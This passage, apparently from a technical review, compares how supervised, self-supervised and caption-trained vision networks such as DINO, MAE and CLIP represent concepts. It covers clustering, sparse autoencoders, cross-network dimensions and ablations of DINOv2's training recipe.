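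| OBoW | ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet labels | ResNet-50 | not given | 83.2 |
| MoCo, version 3 | ViT-Base | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| DINO | ViT-Base | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet labels | ViT-Base | not given | 94.4 |

Networks with more accurate probes generally score higher, with exceptions. Among the ResNets in the table, DINO has the best probe accuracy but scores lower than OBoW, which trains by predicting a summary of an image's visual patterns. Methods that form clusters during training tend to score higher than others of similar accuracy, which is unsurprising because the test is also based on clusters.

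In both architectures, the supervised network leads the best self-supervised one by 12 or 13 points, so there is still a gap for clusters, even between networks with good probe accuracy. It is less clear how much of this gap reflects interpretability, because the concepts include the ImageNet labels, which the supervised networks were trained to predict. The number of clusters also equals the number of classes. Laina and colleagues took the vectors from ImageNet's training pictures, which the supervised networks had already seen with their labels, so a network that had partly memorized those labels would score higher.

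Testing on other pictures without the ImageNet labels would reduce this bias. Laina and colleagues did this for four self-supervised networks on Places365, and the networks ranked in much the same order, but they reported no results there for a supervised network.

The study also measures how much different kinds of concept add to the ImageNet labels, which is relevant to the earlier finding that textures dominate. Adding textures raised the score by 1.04 points for the first version of MoCo and 0.43 for the second, but lowered it by 0.36 for the third. Adding materials raised the score by 2.93 points for the first version and 0.21 for the third. So as contrastive networks improved, their clusters came closer to ImageNet's classes and depended less on texture and material, even though the networks were trained without class labels.

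The labels still left out some sensible distinctions. For example, one cluster from MoCo v2 contained French horns being played, and another contained French horns without a player. The linear model confused the two clusters until it received concepts such as "person" and "human hand".

### Clusters of patches in masked-image networks

A network may produce a sensible vector for a whole picture without doing so for its parts. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) clustered patch vectors across many pictures, coloured each patch by its cluster, and compared the resulting maps with hand-drawn outlines. They tested eight self-supervised transformers, including MAE, DINO and MoCo v3, along with a supervised ViT and CLIP.

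The largest differences appeared in the keys and queries, two intermediate vectors that a transformer computes for each patch to determine which patches should exchange information. In networks trained with masking, these vectors group largely by position. In MAE, for instance, the vectors for the bottom-left corner of every picture fall in the same cluster, whatever the corner shows. DINO's vectors group by position much less. DINOv2 shares most of its objective with DINO but resembles MAE here, probably because it adds the masking task.

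The network needs a hidden patch's position to predict its contents. This training task seems to have led the network to represent layout, as with the corner unit in the earlier context-prediction network.

Some grouping by position is correct, because sky is usually at the top of a photograph and people are often near the middle. Yu and colleagues therefore measured this grouping in the human outlines too, and found it weaker there than in any of the networks. The keys and queries of masked-image networks also matched the outlines noticeably worse than other kinds of vector did. The remaining patch vectors in these networks matched better, so the networks represent objects, but not in every part of each layer.

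A middle layer typically matched the outlines best. The supervised network and CLIP progressively lost fine detail in their deeper layers. This supports the earlier concern that scoring only the last layer can disadvantage some kinds of network.

### Directions in CLIP and DINOv2

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier search for directions. They approximate a network's vector $x$ by a weighted sum:

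$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here each $d_j$ is a learned direction and $f_j(x)$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2. Each autoencoder had 24,576 features, or 32 for every unit in a ViT-Base.

CLIP had features for quite abstract things. One responded to car crashes, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. Another responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. A search for the closest matches in DINOv2 found one feature that was active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. For accidents, DINOv2 had separate features for visible details such as crumpled metal, and no single feature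 covered both photographs and drawings.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned from captions to group things that look different but mean the same. A photograph and a cartoon can both be captioned "crash", so training on captions encourages a network to represent them similarly, while training on two views of one photograph does not.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence consists of a few hand-picked examples. The search looked in DINOv2 for concepts found in CLIP, so it could only reveal concepts that DINOv2 lacks. A search in the other direction might find visual distinctions that DINOv2 has and CLIP doesn't. The two networks were also trained on different images, and whether a network has a feature for Brazil presumably depends on how many pictures of Brazil its training data included.

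Some of DINOv2's directions do seem to represent things people can name. Stevens and colleagues trained a simple classifier to label each patch of a scene from DINOv2's vectors, then turned off one feature that seemed to represent sand. The classifier relabelled the sand patches as "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels elsewhere hardly changed. Turning off a feature for blue feathers in CLIP had a similarly narrow effect. The prediction changed from a blue jay to a Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. These are individual demonstrations, but the sand example shows that a classifier can depend on such a direction even in a network trained without labels or captions.

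A much larger study suggests that the objective matters less than these examples imply. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 networks, some trained with labels, some with captions and some with neither. For each network, they measured how similarly it represents every pair of pictures in a set of 22,248 pictures of objects. They then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, with a score for how strongly each picture belongs to each dimension. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the similarities, so these dimensions are closer to directions than to units.

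Next, they measured how often each dimension recurs in other networks, and showed people the 64 pictures that belong most strongly to it. People found no common theme in 78% of the dimensions that were most specific to one network. Among the most widely shared dimensions, 4% had no theme, and 80% had one related to meaning, whether or not the pictures also looked alike. Differences in objective, architecture or training data did not explain which dimensions recurred.

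The training objective did not matter, which suggests that networks of different kinds share many of the nameable dimensions. If only label-trained networks had these dimensions, the objective would probably matter. But how often a dimension recurs across networks does not show how many nameable dimensions each network has, and a self-supervised network could share some of them and still have fewer. The comparison with CLIP's feature for Brazil is also loose, because 50 dimensions are enough for broad groups such as animals or food but not for individual countries.

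### CLIP and DINO trained on the same pictures

The published CLIP network processed about 33 times as many pictures during training as the published DINO network. CLIP made 32 passes through 400 million pictures, or 12.8 billion in total, while DINO made 300 passes through ImageNet, or 384 million in total. Any difference between the two networks could therefore come from the captions or from the additional pictures.

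Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed most of these differences by training CLIP and DINO from scratch. Both used a ViT-Base and trained for 20 passes over the same 10 million images, with the same optimizer and learning rate, but CLIP also received the captions. Linear probes on ImageNet scored 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO, so neither network was simply better trained.

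They tested the whole vector for each picture, not its units, directions or clusters. They searched the training pictures for pairs that one network, CLIP or DINO, represents as very similar (a cosine above 0.8) and the other doesn't (below 0.5). Pairs that only CLIP represented as similar tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same written text, while those that only DINO represented as similar tended to share colours or a visual style.

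They backed this up with two small measurements. On pictures of different letters and digits, the average similarity between pictures was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separates the characters better. On simple patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. This difference is in the direction they expected, but it is too small to give much support to the claim that DINO is more sensitive to visual patterns. The result for letters and digits is clearer, but it concerns reading, which captions directly encourage whenever they repeat the words in a picture.

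Linear probes for finer categories add some evidence about objects. CLIP scored 74.7% on car models and DINO scored 54.1%. On bird species, they scored 52.3% and 43.0%. On flowers, DINO scored slightly higher, 80.7% to CLIP's 78.7%. Perhaps people who post photographs of cars tend to name the car's model, which would give CLIP something close to a label.

This experiment supports a stronger conclusion than the autoencoder study because the pictures, architecture and length of training can't explain the difference, which leaves the objective and the captions it needs. The shared settings might have suited one method better, but the nearly equal ImageNet scores suggest that this is a minor problem. The conclusion is also narrower. The experiment shows that captions make a network's overall measure of similarity depend more on objects and text, but not that they create features for accidents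 or countries, let alone single units for them. Dissecting the two networks, or training a sparse autoencoder on each, would test units and directions under the same controls. Liu and colleagues have published their code, so others could repeat the training.

CLIP's advantage fits the older finding that a network trained to write captions had many object detectors. DINO's equal score on ImageNet shows again that networks with the same probe accuracy can differ in what they represent as similar.

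### Which part of DINO's training matters

DINOv2 has clusters, directions and some units that people can name, but its training combines several ingredients. Sunagad and colleagues retrained a large ViT on ImageNet's pictures more than 20 times, changing the recipe each time. They tested how well each model classified a picture from its ten most similar training pictures, and how well it matched patches of one picture to patches of another. For example, a patch on one cat's left ear should best match a patch near the left ear of a different cat. This second test compares whole patch vectors, so it doesn't measure individual units either.

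| Training | Classification | Matching between pictures |
|---|---|---|
| full DINOv2 (large and small crops, masking) | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| without masking | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| two large crops only | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| one large crop and eight small ones | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| one crop in four different colourings | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| crops from different pictures of one ImageNet class | 31.0 | 7.3 |
| masking only | 1.8 | 6.8 |

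The scores are percentages. Training with only two large crops of each picture gives almost the same matching score as DINO's full recipe without masking. The small crops mainly help classification. Masking raises the matching score by about ten points when added to the full recipe, but fails almost completely when used alone.

The crops have to cover different parts of the picture. If all the views show the same region and differ only in colour, the matching score drops to 20.1. A network trained on crops from different places has to give a similar output when an object moves, changes size or is partly cut off, and it can do this by representing the object or its parts. ImageNet probably makes this easier, because its photographs usually show one main object that appears in both large crops.

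The test with different pictures of one class is the most relevant to labels, because choosing those pictures requires knowing their ImageNet classes. The network in this test did far worse on both measures than one that had only two crops of the same picture, so adding human labels to an objective doesn't automatically make a network's features more meaningful. An ordinary classifier uses labels differently, so this result doesn't mean that it would also do badly.

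The failure of masking alone also may not extend to MAE. In the version that failed, the student predicts the teacher's vectors, and the teacher is an average of earlier students, so nothing outside the two copies ties their vectors to the content of a picture. MAE predicts the picture's pixels, which stay the same however the network changes. Conclusions about MAE therefore need evidence from MAE itself, such as the patch clusters of Yu and colleagues.

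The best crop size also depends on the measure. When both crops covered the same fixed fraction of the picture, classification was best at 40% and matching object parts between pictures was best at 60%. Tuning DINO for ImageNet accuracy would therefore favor crops that are too small for the best matching. All of these runs used ImageNet and modest computing power, and Sunagad and colleagues note that each ingredient's contribution may change with more data.
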